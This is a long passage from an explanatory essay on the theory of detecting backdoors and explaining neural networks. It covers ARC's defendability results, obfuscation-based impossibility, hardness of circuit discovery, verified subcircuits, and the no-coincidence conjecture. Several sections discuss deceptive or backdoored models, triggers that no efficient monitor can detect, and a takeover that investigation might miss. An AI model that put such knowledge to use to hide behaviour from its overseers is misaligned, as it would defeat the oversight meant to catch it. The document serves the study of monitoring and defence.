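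The constant 15 comes from a trade-off in choosing m, which is roughly the number of examples in each sample. The learner learns more from a larger sample, but a larger sample is also more likely to include an altered answer. The proof sets m to about 1/(5ε), which keeps the chance of including one to at most 1 in 5. The best general learner is then wrong with probability at most d/m, or about 5dε. Voting over many independent samples removes the errors caused by altered answers, but not the learner's own errors, because a learner that misjudges a particular input may misjudge it every time. Allowing for the learner's own errors triples the bound to about 15dε.

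ARC says that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. For the 70-billion-parameter model of the previous section, the formulas then imply that if a backdoor changes more than about one answer in 70 billion, even an unlimited defender may do no better than guessing against a worst-case attacker. For the defender to be guaranteed a 99% win rate, the backdoor must change fewer than about one answer in 100 trillion.

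ARC argues that deceptive behaviour that survives training would have to be rare, occurring about once per d inputs, where d is the number of parameters in the model. If the training set has about d examples, a model that misbehaved much more often would do so repeatedly during training, and training would remove the behaviour. On this argument, the information needed to catch a deceptive model is available.

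But ARC doubts that learning a new model from scratch would work on a deceptive model, since ordinary training produced the deception the first time and could do so again. Sampling also avoids the trigger only because the trigger was chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues analyse another method, which averages over functions close to the suspect one. Its theoretical guarantee is slightly weaker, but it might take less compute in practice, because a defender could approximate it by making small random changes to the network's weights instead of training again. It could still fail if deception is a simple, general strategy that survives such averaging.

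### What a defender can do in polynomial time

The general learner in that proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues therefore call a class *efficiently defendable* if a polynomial-time method wins with any required confidence 1 − δ when the backdoor is sufficiently rare. Specifically, ε must be below one over some polynomial in the input length n and 1/δ.

Every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the learning algorithm in the voting method above. In 1984 Leslie Valiant defined a class as efficiently learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm, given random labelled examples, can with high probability produce a rule that is wrong on only a small fraction of new examples. Researchers call this PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct".

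The reverse isn't true. In a class of 2ⁿ functions with random answers, no function can be learned from a feasible number of examples. But any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so none can be a backdoored copy of another, and the defender wins by always answering "clean". Christiano and colleagues also give a version in which backdoors do exist. Each function's description may include one exceptional input, and the defender checks whether the current input is that exception. The paper acknowledges that these examples are contrived, but they show that a defender who reads the description can succeed where learning from examples is infeasible.

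Christiano and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscators exist, the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits is not efficiently defendable, because it is rich enough to contain obfuscated programs. The attacker can make f and f* differ on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs, and no polynomial-time defender wins noticeably more than half the time.

A defender with unlimited time would almost always win the same game. The VC dimension d of polynomial-size circuits is at most polynomial in n, so dε approaches zero as n grows when ε is 2⁻ⁿ. With n = 300, for example, the two circuits would agree on all but one of about 10⁹⁰ inputs. The circuit's description therefore contains all the information the defender needs, but none of it is usable in the sense of Xu and colleagues from the previous section.

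The theorem shows that no single monitor that runs in polynomial time succeeds against every attacker. This covers probes, verbalizers and methods that nobody has invented yet, but it leaves open whether a given monitor works on most circuits. The theorem also assumes that the defender has no independent way to judge the network's answer, but a bank's auditor who can see that an applicant has defaulted on five loans has reason to doubt an approval, whatever the network's internals look like.

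Decision trees show how much a readable structure can help. Each step in a decision tree checks one bit of the input, and the result determines which bit to check next, until the path ends at a leaf labeled yes or no. If the inputs are uniformly random, 1/2ᵏ of them reach any given leaf that is k checks deep.

Suppose the original tree reaches its answer to the trigger after j questions, and the backdoored tree reaches the opposite answer after k. Any input that matches the trigger on all those questions ends at the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on that input too. Such inputs make up at least 1/2^(j+k) of the total. A valid backdoor can change at most a fraction ε, which gives

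1/2^(j+k) ≤ ε.

If ε is tiny, j and k can't both be small. The original tree is unlikely to have the deep leaf, because it has a limited number of leaves and few inputs reach the deep ones. The defender therefore counts the questions as the tree runs and raises an alarm if there are too many.

For trees with up to 1,000 leaves and a target of 99%, the test flags an input when it reaches 17 questions. Fewer than 1% of random inputs reach that point in a clean tree, but 99% of triggers do in a backdoored tree if the backdoor changes fewer than one answer in 10 billion. The test needs no examples and takes only as long as evaluating the tree once.

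Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses the way the function reached its answer. It depends on the inputs being uniformly random, and it doesn't extend easily to richer classes. Checking each gate of a Boolean formula for unusual combinations of inputs can miss a backdoor. Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor in which every gate receives every combination at least one time in eight. Rewriting that formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that switches on for only one input in 2ⁿ⁻¹. A defence might therefore start by rewriting the formula, but nobody has shown how to find the revealing form in general.

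### Does the theorem reach a real network?

Nobody could carry out the attack on a language model today. *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026) says that the most conservative obfuscation methods would take longer to run than the lifetime of the universe. A newer method, diamond iO, would need less computation, but the paper still describes the amount as "planetary", which is infeasible, and the method depends on less tested assumptions. The obfuscator in the theorem runs in polynomial time, but that doesn't make it practical. This impracticality matters more for concerns about a particular model next year than for the question of whether every possible network has a feasible decoder.

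The theorem doesn't directly apply to a single forward pass of a transformer, which has a fixed number of layers. ARC notes that Boolean circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks, which is true if the networks can grow deeper as the problem grows. But if a transformer's numbers have limited precision, a single forward pass belongs to a class called TC⁰, which contains what circuits can compute with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many gates, including gates that take a majority vote of their inputs. Most researchers believe that TC⁰ is much weaker than polynomial-size circuits in general, and its circuits may be unable to run obfuscated programs.

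There is little reason to expect shallow circuits to be easy to read. Cryptographers have candidates for pseudorandom functions that TC⁰ circuits can compute. Without such a function's secret key, no polynomial-time observer can distinguish its outputs from random bits. If the candidates are secure, no efficient algorithm can learn TC⁰, so the defence that relies on learning is unavailable. This wouldn't prove that defence is impossible, because the random functions above were impossible to learn but trivial to defend.

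Christiano and colleagues pose the question for a slightly larger class, circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length, and leave it open. No efficient algorithm can learn this class if computing cube roots in modular arithmetic is hard, an assumption closely related to RSA encryption. Every TC⁰ circuit can be rewritten as a circuit in this larger class, so an efficient defence for the larger class would also work for a single pass of a transformer, but a proof that no such defence exists would leave the transformer's case undecided.

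The theorem applies more directly to a model that writes a long chain of thought. As the previous section explained, a transformer can simulate any circuit, including an obfuscated one, if it writes enough steps. But the intermediate steps would appear in the transcript as long runs of meaningless symbols. Even if a monitor couldn't determine whether they concealed a backdoor, it could easily detect that the model wasn't reasoning in readable English.

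Obfuscation hides what a program does internally, but it doesn't hide that someone has obfuscated it. In the theorem, the clean circuit is as unreadable as the backdoored one, so a defender who rejects everything unreadable raises a false alarm half the time and loses the game. A company could still refuse to deploy any network it couldn't read. This would currently rule out nearly every large model, since, as ARC observes, most trained networks are largely obfuscated to people in an informal sense. The policy would become realistic if researchers learned to train readable networks.

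### How firm the assumptions are in December 2026

The impossibility theorem depends on two conditions that nobody has proved. It requires at least that P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, a learner could quickly find a small circuit that fits any set of examples, so polynomial-size circuits would be efficiently learnable and therefore efficiently defendable. Anyone who bases the infeasibility view on this theorem is therefore assuming that P ≠ NP, which is unproved, along with stronger conjectures.

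P versus NP is still open, but Anthropic and then OpenAI proved its algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, in November 2026. Circuits that add and multiply therefore need more than polynomially many gates to compute the permanent of a matrix, although polynomially many are enough for the similar-looking determinant. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) says the result raised his confidence in P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%. He had lowered it from 97% a few weeks earlier, after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted. Neither VP ≠ VNP nor P ≠ NP would establish that one-way functions exist, which is a stronger assumption.

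3-SAT is a logic puzzle in which you look for true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions, each on three variables. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time to solve it must grow exponentially with the number of variables, n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm that also counts the solutions, in the same week as the OpenAI proof mentioned in the previous section. A simpler refutation had appeared by late November, according to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

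These algorithms are still far from polynomial time. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's method only does exhaustive search until the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with about 39,000 digits. Cryptography relies on certain problems having no polynomial-time solution, which could be true even if the hypothesis is false.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the affected systems, but said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Zvi (2026) reports in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that, as far as outsiders can tell, nobody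 has "cracked" deployed encryption.

How this affects obfuscation depends on which problems must be hard for obfuscation to be secure. The 2021 construction relies on four assumptions. Two are about the difficulty of solving linear equations with small errors added, the third is that a very simple kind of pseudorandom generator is secure, and the fourth concerns certain groups built from elliptic curves. All four must hold against attackers with somewhat more than polynomial time. The elliptic-curve assumption looks the weakest, because a large quantum computer would break it. Since the companies haven't said what they found, nobody outside them can tell whether an ordinary computer could break it too.

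Learning with errors, one of the assumptions about noisy equations, is the basis of lattice cryptography. Anthropic published separate results on lattices in November, and the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of outside cryptographers, assessed them in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The main result is a quantum attack on structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularity that makes encryption faster. The attack's running time grows like n^(log n), only slightly faster than a polynomial. At the sizes used in practice, however, it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agrees that the attack doesn't break lattice-based cryptography.

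The obfuscation construction uses *unstructured* lattices. Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, and CIRG says that other findings in the same collection strengthen their theoretical foundation. Jain, Lin and Sahai published a version in 2022 that doesn't need the lattice assumption, though it still needs elliptic curves. ARC suggests that the theorem might need only a weaker tool than full obfuscation, one that cryptographers have already built from unstructured lattices alone. If ARC is right, the theorem would rest on some of the better-supported assumptions in cryptography.

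CIRG also mentions other attacks on structured lattices, which run on ordinary computers and use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. They are only slightly faster than exponential. Still, the refutation of a conjecture that cryptography didn't rely on led within weeks to new attacks on cryptographic problems. Goldwasser, who led the 2022 work on backdoors, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that stress-testing strengthens cryptography. An assumption that survives a serious attack by these models has better support than one that only people have tested.

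Under the theorem, polynomial-size circuits have no efficient defence if secure obfuscation and one-way functions exist. Breaking one cipher doesn't refute this, because it shows only that this cipher was insecure, and others may be secure. To refute the premise, someone would have to show that no secure obfuscator can exist.

That could happen if every possible system of public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate privately without agreeing on a key beforehand, turned out to be insecure. Cryptographers know how to build public-key encryption from an obfuscator and a one-way function, so at least one of those two couldn't exist. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, warns that public-key encryption depends on shaky mathematical assumptions that AI might overturn. One-way functions could still exist, in which case a network could store a scrambled password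 that no inspector could recover from the weights. But this theorem would no longer rule out a monitor that recognises the password when someone types it in.

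## The view that finding a network's working parts is intractable

The obfuscation theorem assumes an attacker who deliberately hides what a network does. Other theorems suggest that a network can be infeasible to explain even if nobody has hidden anything. They concern a common task in interpretability research, which is to find the smallest subcircuit of a network that produces a given behaviour on its own. Researchers want the smallest one because a mechanism with fewer parts is easier to understand.

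### A ten-unit example

Suppose a network of ten units stores part of a wedding guest list. Four units stand for the guests Ann, Bob, Cat and Dan. Four more stand for pairs of friends: Ann and Bob, Ann and Cat, Bob and Cat, and Cat and Dan. The remaining two are the input and the output. An input of 1 turns on all the guest units, a pair unit turns on when both of its guest units are on, and the output is 1 when at least three pair units are on.

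All four pair units are on in the full network, so the output is 1. We want to remove as many units as possible, by holding their activations at zero, while keeping that output. A brute-force search tests every subcircuit. Each of the ten units is either in or out, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subcircuits to test. Seven of them still output 1, and the smallest has eight units: the input, the output, Ann, Bob, Cat and the three friendships among them.

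A laptop can check 1,024 candidates almost instantly. A network of a thousand units has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, or about 10³⁰¹.

Removing units one at a time and putting back any that matter would be much quicker. But suppose this search begins by removing the friendship between Ann and Cat. The other three pair units keep the output at 1, so the removal stands. Every remaining unit now matters, so the search stops at nine units. This subcircuit is **minimal**, meaning that no smaller subcircuit inside it works, but it isn't the smallest in the network.

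In this network, finding the smallest subcircuit means finding three guests who are all friends with one another. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) uses the same construction to turn any list of friendships into a network. A fast method for finding smallest subcircuits would then also find large groups of mutual friends in any list. That problem is known to be NP-hard, so finding the smallest subcircuit is NP-hard too, even if the subcircuit only has to work on a single known input.

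Adolfi and colleagues wrote the paper for cognitive scientists, some of whom hope that artificial networks will be easier to study than brains because researchers can record and alter every unit. Full access makes each experiment easy, but the number of subcircuits to test doubles with each added unit, and they conclude that such access doesn't translate directly into efficient answers.

### Earlier results about inputs

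Complexity theorists had already studied explanations in terms of a network's inputs. Suppose a bank's network refuses a loan, and the applicant wants the shortest list of facts from the application that guarantee a refusal whatever the rest says. In 2019 Stephan Wäldchen and three colleagues studied a looser version, in which the listed facts only have to make a refusal likely when the other facts are random. They proved that finding a short list is NP-hard. It is probably much harder than that, because even checking a proposed list means counting the ways to fill in the rest that lead to a refusal. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a list anywhere near the shortest.

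Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used questions like these to compare kinds of model. They call one kind more interpretable than another if the same question falls in an easier complexity class. A perceptron makes its decision from a single weighted sum, so it is easy to find the shortest list of decisive facts by sorting the facts by how strongly each one favours the decision and taking them from the top. For binary decision diagrams, which generalise decision trees, finding this list is NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP).

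For networks with several layers, the problem is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which most researchers believe is harder still. Problems in Σ₂ᵖ involve deciding whether something exists that works in every case. Here, that means a short list of facts that guarantees a refusal no matter how the rest are filled in.

These results fit the common view that simple models are easier to interpret than neural networks, but they don't settle which simple models are best. Counting how many completions of a half-finished application lead to approval is easy for decision diagrams and hard for perceptrons. Barceló and colleagues also don't claim that complexity is the right definition of interpretability.

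### How hard each question about subcircuits is

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) extend this analysis from a network's inputs to its units. They study plain layered networks like the XOR example, where a subcircuit can be any set of units together with the connections between them. Transformers contain layered networks of this kind, so the results are also relevant to searches for individual neurons in language models.

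A subcircuit is *sufficient* if it produces the network's output by itself. Most of the other questions they analyse correspond to common experiments. In *ablation*, researchers switch units off and see whether the output changes. In *clamping*, researchers hold units at some other fixed value. In *patching*, researchers copy activations from a run on one input into a run on another, and see whether the second run then produces the first run's output.

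The results also involve the classes coNP and #P. A problem is in coNP if a "no" answer comes with evidence that we can check in polynomial time. #P contains problems of counting solutions.

| Question | For one known input | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient subcircuit of at most *u* units? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is there a minimal one of at most *u* units? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
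| How many sufficient subcircuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Can ablating at most *u* units change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can clamping at most *u* units change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can patching at most *k* units carry over another run's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do some *k* units overlap with every sufficient subcircuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
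| Does the output survive the loss of any *k* units from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient subcircuit | polynomial time | open |
| Find a quasi-minimal set of units to patch | polynomial time | open |
| Which units respond to one set of inputs and not to another? | polynomial time | open |

The two columns differ because their answers take different amounts of work to check. We can check a subcircuit on one input by running it once, but checking it on every input means making sure there are no exceptions, and a network that takes 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a subcircuit matches the network on the researchers' test data but not on other inputs.

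### Shallow networks and approximate answers

An NP-hard problem can still be manageable if the running time grows steeply only with a quantity that stays small. For example, a method that took 2ᵈ × n steps for a network with d layers and n units would be fast for shallow networks of any width. Researchers call such problems *fixed-parameter tractable*.

Adolfi and colleagues show that most of the hard questions in the table probably stay hard even when the network or the requested subcircuit is restricted. For finding a sufficient subcircuit, it doesn't help to limit the network's depth, number of inputs, number of outputs or largest weight, or the size of the requested subcircuit. The guest-list construction shows why, because it always produces a network with four layers, one input and one output, however many guests there are. Someone looking for ten mutual friends among 1,000 guests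 could try every group of ten, but there are about 2.6 × 10²³ such groups.

One exception is checking whether an output stays the same when we remove units from a particular set. The number of combinations to test grows exponentially, but it depends only on the size of that set. For a set of 20 units and one input, we can test every combination in about a million runs.

The NP-hardness results depend only on the conjecture that P ≠ NP, but the results about small parameters depend on a stronger one, FPT ≠ W[1].

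A subcircuit a few units larger than the smallest would usually be good enough, but no polynomial-time method can guarantee finding one within a fixed number of units of the smallest. Suppose a method never exceeded the smallest by more than five units. We could join six copies of a hard network into one and run the method on that. At most five extra units would be spread over the six copies, so at least one copy would have none, and we would have solved the original problem exactly.

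Adolfi and colleagues also rule out a method that can get within whatever percentage of the smallest size we choose, such as 1%. This still leaves room for a method that guarantees a subcircuit at most, say, twice the smallest size. The proof in the 2024 paper uses networks in which the smallest subcircuit contains more than half of the units, as long as every point in the underlying graph has at least one connection. For these networks, returning the whole network would meet that guarantee.

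They also rule out polynomial-time methods that are right in all but a small number of cases. This doesn't show that typical cases are hard, because the number of possible networks grows exponentially with size, and a method that failed on only one network in a million would still fail on too many to meet this standard.

### Does the worst case matter?

If P ≠ NP, these theorems show that no polynomial-time method can find the smallest subcircuit in every network, which is a narrow form of the infeasibility claim. But the hard networks in the proofs are built by hand from graphs, and training may never produce networks like them.

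Adolfi and colleagues reply that we know too little about trained networks to assume anything better than the worst case. They point out that existing search methods often disagree with one another or find subcircuits that don't match the network, as we would expect if the problem were hard in practice. This is weak evidence, because Méloux and colleagues found thousands of equally valid explanations for some tiny networks, so two methods could disagree even if both had found a correct subcircuit. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, but they think the evidence so far is against it.

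### Settling for less than the smallest

Adolfi and colleagues propose a weaker goal, the *quasi-minimal* subcircuit, which is sufficient and contains at least one unit known to be essential. To find one, an algorithm puts the units in any order and removes the first half. If the output stays the same, it removes half of the rest too. If the output changes, it restores half of what it removed. Each step halves the range that must contain a unit whose removal changes the output, until only one unit is left in it. This takes about 10 runs for a thousand units and 30 for a billion.

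The guarantee is weak, however, because even the entire guest-list network is quasi-minimal, since removing Cat turns off three of the four pairs. Practical methods often find something much smaller. In 2023 Arthur Conmy and colleagues published an automated method that tests components one at a time and removes those with little effect on behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues think a polynomial-time method like this is unlikely to solve the hard problems in the table. They think it sometimes gives interesting results because it is good at finding quasi-minimal subcircuits.

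A subcircuit with some superfluous units can be good enough for someone who wants to know how a network adds two numbers. But even the smallest sufficient subcircuit may not help someone who wants to disable a dangerous behaviour, because another part of the network could produce the same behaviour once that subcircuit is removed. They would need to find the units that every sufficient subcircuit relies on, which is NP-hard.

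The last row of the table is closest to what many monitors need. We can look for units that respond to harmful requests but not to harmless ones by running the network on examples of both and comparing each unit's activations.

### Solvers and certified subcircuits

Specialised software often solves the NP-hard problems that airlines and chip designers regularly face. Five of the one-input questions in the table are NP-complete, so researchers could translate them into logic problems and use existing solvers. The question about subcircuits that are sufficient on every input probably has no such efficient translation.

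Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to get guarantees that hold for more than single inputs. They use a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a network's output stays within certain limits for every input in a region. Here the region contains every small change to a few chosen images. They run the full network and a candidate subcircuit side by side on the same input, and the verifier tries to prove that the outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance. Starting from the full network, they remove one component at a time and keep each removal that the verifier can certify.

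They compared this with a search that tests subcircuits only on the chosen images. The components were either neurons or filters, which are groups of units that detect the same pattern at different positions in an image.

| Task | Components in the network | Time with the verifier | Time without it | Subcircuits found without it that hold across the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 612 s | 0.3 s | 19.2% |
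| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 991 s | 0.1 s | 27.6% |
| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 2,971 s | 0.2 s | 46.5% |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 180 s | 0.01 s | 9.5% |

The verified subcircuits all hold across the region and are only slightly larger than those from the simpler search. So that search missed components that the network needs when an image changes slightly. A different guarantee, which covers the values the removed components could have, took up to 90 minutes per subcircuit.

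The regions are small, and enlarging them makes the explanations less useful. When Hadad and colleagues let the pixels of the handwritten digits vary five times as much, the average certified subcircuit grew from about 16 neurons to 29, almost the whole network.

They also look for the smallest subcircuit by first finding *blocking sets*, which are groups of components whose removal breaks the behaviour. Any working subcircuit must contain at least one component from every blocking set, and the smallest collection that does this is the smallest subcircuit.

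In the guest-list network, removing any one of the input, the output, Ann, Bob or Cat breaks the output, so all five must stay. Removing any two pair units also breaks it, so at least three pair units must stay. A working subcircuit therefore needs at least eight units, which is the size that brute force found. Testing the removal of each unit and each pair of units takes 55 tests, compared with 1,024 for brute force.

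Choosing the smallest collection is another NP-complete problem, but modern solvers often handle it well. The method also requires that adding components to a working subcircuit never breaks it, and Hadad and colleagues give conditions that guarantee this. In their experiments on handwritten digits, they searched for blocking sets of up to three neurons, which gave a lower bound on the size of the smallest subcircuit. In some runs, the subcircuits they found were exactly that size.

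Finding the blocking sets becomes the obstacle in larger networks. A network with 31 neurons has 4,991 sets of up to three neurons to test, and one with a thousand has about 167 million. At 20 seconds per test, roughly the average for removing one neuron in the digit network, testing them all would take a single machine about a century. The tests would also get slower, because verification is itself NP-hard. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

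In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) work with larger networks by instead certifying that a search's result is stable when its examples change. A search for the parts of a network that recognise crocodiles, for instance, may give a different answer if someone swaps a few of the example photographs. Anani and colleagues run an existing search method on many random subsets of the examples and keep the components it almost always selects. They prove, with 99.9% confidence, that these components would stay the same after a limited number of changes to the examples.

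For ResNet-101, an image classifier with 3,840 candidate components, this increases the time from 1.0 seconds to only 2.4, because the repeated searches reuse stored scores. The method was also used to search among 32,491 connections in GPT-2 Small, a language model.

In the main image experiments, the guarantee covers a change to only one of 50 photographs. It also doesn't establish that the subcircuit is the smallest, or that it does what the network does. On a collection of photographs chosen to fool image classifiers, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified subcircuits were right 94% of the time, so the subcircuits can't be reproducing the network's behaviour on those photographs. Anani and colleagues think certification removes misleading components, but they tested each subcircuit only on photographs of its own class, so a subcircuit that always named that class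 would get a perfect score.

### Checking an explanation instead of finding one

Checking an explanation can be much easier than finding one, so a company that trains a network could be required to supply an explanation for an auditor to check. If the explanation is a subcircuit for one input, the auditor only has to run it once. It is still hard to confirm that the subcircuit works on every input, or that no smaller one would work.

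In 2022 Wäldchen and other colleagues proposed Merlin-Arthur classifiers, named after a kind of interactive proof in complexity theory. Arthur is a classifier that sees only a small part of each image and may answer "don't know". Merlin is an algorithm that chooses parts to help Arthur answer correctly, while a third algorithm, Morgana, chooses parts to make Arthur answer wrongly.

Merlin and Arthur could develop a code if Morgana were absent. Merlin might show a patch of sky for every cat and a patch of grass for every dog, and Arthur could learn to answer correctly even if sky and grass were equally common in pictures of both animals. The patches would then be useless as explanations. Morgana makes this code fail by showing Arthur the sky in pictures of dogs. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that if Arthur is usually right with Merlin and rarely wrong with Morgana, the parts Merlin chooses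 must contain real information about the class. An auditor can estimate both rates from test images without analysing any network's internals.

The proof assumes that Morgana is about as good at finding misleading parts as Merlin is at finding helpful ones. An auditor who doesn't trust the company's version of Morgana has to train another, which takes computing resources comparable to the designer's. The guarantee also gets weaker if features that are spread across many images of one class are concentrated in a few images of the other, because Morgana can then use them only on those few. Since the explanations are parts of the input, they don't show which units inside Arthur produced the decision.

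## The view that trained networks can be explained at about the cost of training

The searches in the previous section are for explanations that a person could understand. ARC doubts that large networks have complete explanations of this kind, and thinks safety doesn't require them. An explanation can be as large and unreadable as the network itself, provided an algorithm can use it to answer questions about what the network does. ARC hopes to find such explanations with about as much computation as training the network takes.

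ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes how a company might use an explanation of a trained network. Suppose the company has a catastrophe detector, perhaps a team of AI models that carefully investigates each output of a new model. The detector is too slow to check every output in deployment, so the company wants to know beforehand how often the new model would set it off. Running the model on random inputs and counting the alarms works badly for rare events, because a million runs will probably miss something that happens once in a billion.

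Now suppose the detector sounds the alarm only when three conditions all hold, each of which holds once in a million runs. If an explanation of the model and the detector establishes that the conditions are independent, the chance of an alarm is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Estimating this by counting alarms would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs. Estimating the chance of each of the three conditions separately takes about a million runs per condition, or 3 × 10⁶ in total. The result is rough, because a million runs will produce each condition only about once, but it is still useful. It also depends on the conditions being independent. If all three always occurred together, the true chance would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

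Under *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by Christiano, a commenter asked what good an unreadable explanation of a chess program would be. Christiano answered that an algorithm could use it to estimate the program's chance of winning, and the estimate would drop in games where the program wasn't trying to win, though the explanation would never yield the statement "the model is not trying to win". Similarly, if a model began trying to take over, the estimated chance that an investigation would find something horribly wrong should jump. Christiano acknowledged that this would miss a takeover that no investigation could uncover.

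### Searching for the network and its explanation together

In ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, Christiano gives his reason for thinking that explanations are computationally feasible to find. If researchers could define explanations precisely enough for a computer to score them, finding one would be a search problem, much like training. If an explanation also never needs more parameters than the network, a search powerful enough to find the network should be powerful enough to find the explanation.

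The argument is simplest for random search. If 20 bits specify a tiny network, random guessing finds it in about a million tries, and finds a 20-bit explanation in about as many. Real training improves a network in small steps, so Christiano makes the argument one step at a time. If each small change to the network requires an equally small change to the explanation, a program can update the two in parallel. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the explanation of why "happy" and "smile" tend to appear together could also have 175 billion parameters. Nobody could read an explanation that long, but training already searches a space of that size.

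Christiano gives a counterexample to the assumption about size. The Game of Life is a cellular automaton whose rules fit in perhaps 200 bits, but the only explanation for some regularity in its behaviour might be the properties of one particular pattern of 250 cells. An explanation can therefore be larger than the rules that produce the behaviour, and a search only big enough to find the rules would not find the explanation.

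His reply uses gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid. Suppose two cells often light up one after the other because gliders keep crossing them. If the grid started out random, it must be large enough for gliders to form by chance. A program that uses as much computation to generate random patterns as the simulation uses for its random cells will also find gliders. A specific 250-cell pattern has about a 1 in 10⁷⁵ chance of appearing at a given place on a random grid. Unless smaller patterns tend to build it, such a pattern can affect only a simulation so large that a search of equal size would also find the pattern.

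Christiano's revised claim is that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding the network and running it. He presents this as a plausible conjecture. He has no strong argument that it holds in the worst case and no clear counterexample, though ARC has looked at awkward cases such as tests for prime numbers.

Obfuscated programs seem to be a counterexample to this view. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* accepts that analysing a model's finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case if someone had obfuscated them. ARC therefore wants to watch the training run and record each new structure as it forms. The impossibility theorem described earlier doesn't rule this out, because it applies to a defender who has only the finished circuit. But an outside auditor who receives only the weights couldn't use the method, and a company that had already trained its model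 might have to train it again to apply it.

### Coincidences that need a reason

ARC's belief that explanations exist for trained networks comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For instance, if 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, mathematicians would expect to find out why.

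ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a conjecture about circuits. Take a circuit C that turns 3n bits into 3n bits and is **reversible**, meaning that its gates never merge two different inputs. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The **computational no-coincidence conjecture** states that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which takes in C and a string π (here a piece of advice, not the number), such that:

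- for every circuit C with property P, there is some π of polynomial length for which V(C, π) = 1
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, there is no such π.

To see why P would be an outrageous coincidence, let n be 10, so that the circuit has 30 bits. About a million inputs (2²⁰) end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each of them has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we expect about 1,024 such cases. The chance of getting none at all is

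(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ),

or about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵ when n is 10.

Some circuits do have the property, but the ones that come to mind have it because of some identifiable structure. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones. The conjecture is, in effect, that every circuit with the property has some structure like this, which a short string can convey to V.

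ARC's first version concerned circuits that output 1 on every input. That version was uninteresting, because V could ignore π and run the circuit on a few random inputs. Sampling doesn't help with P when n is large, because even an ordinary circuit produces a forbidden output for only one in 2ⁿ of the relevant inputs.

The 99% matters because if V had to reject every circuit that lacks the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. Requiring only 99% allows V to accept circuits that have a good chance of having the property, even if some of them lack it. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and randomizes the rest. We then expect about one forbidden output among the randomized bits, and the chance of none is 1/e, or about 37%. V has to accept the circuits of this kind that happen to have the property, and it can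 accept the others too, since almost no random circuits leave their first n bits unchanged.

Nobody appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture. ARC suspects that if it is true, it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, since it may be impossible to rule out that some circuit has the property by luck. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that a weak version would imply arbitrarily stronger ones, given an extra assumption. A refutation might lead ARC to give up on explaining neural networks in this way.

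The conjecture is about circuits, but ARC is interested in neural networks. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose a version for random neural networks, in which the rare property is that none of a given set of inputs produces an output whose numbers are all negative. This is a coincidence only if the network's outputs for different inputs are nearly independent. If the outputs were strongly correlated, it would be little more surprising for the property to hold for a thousand inputs than for one.

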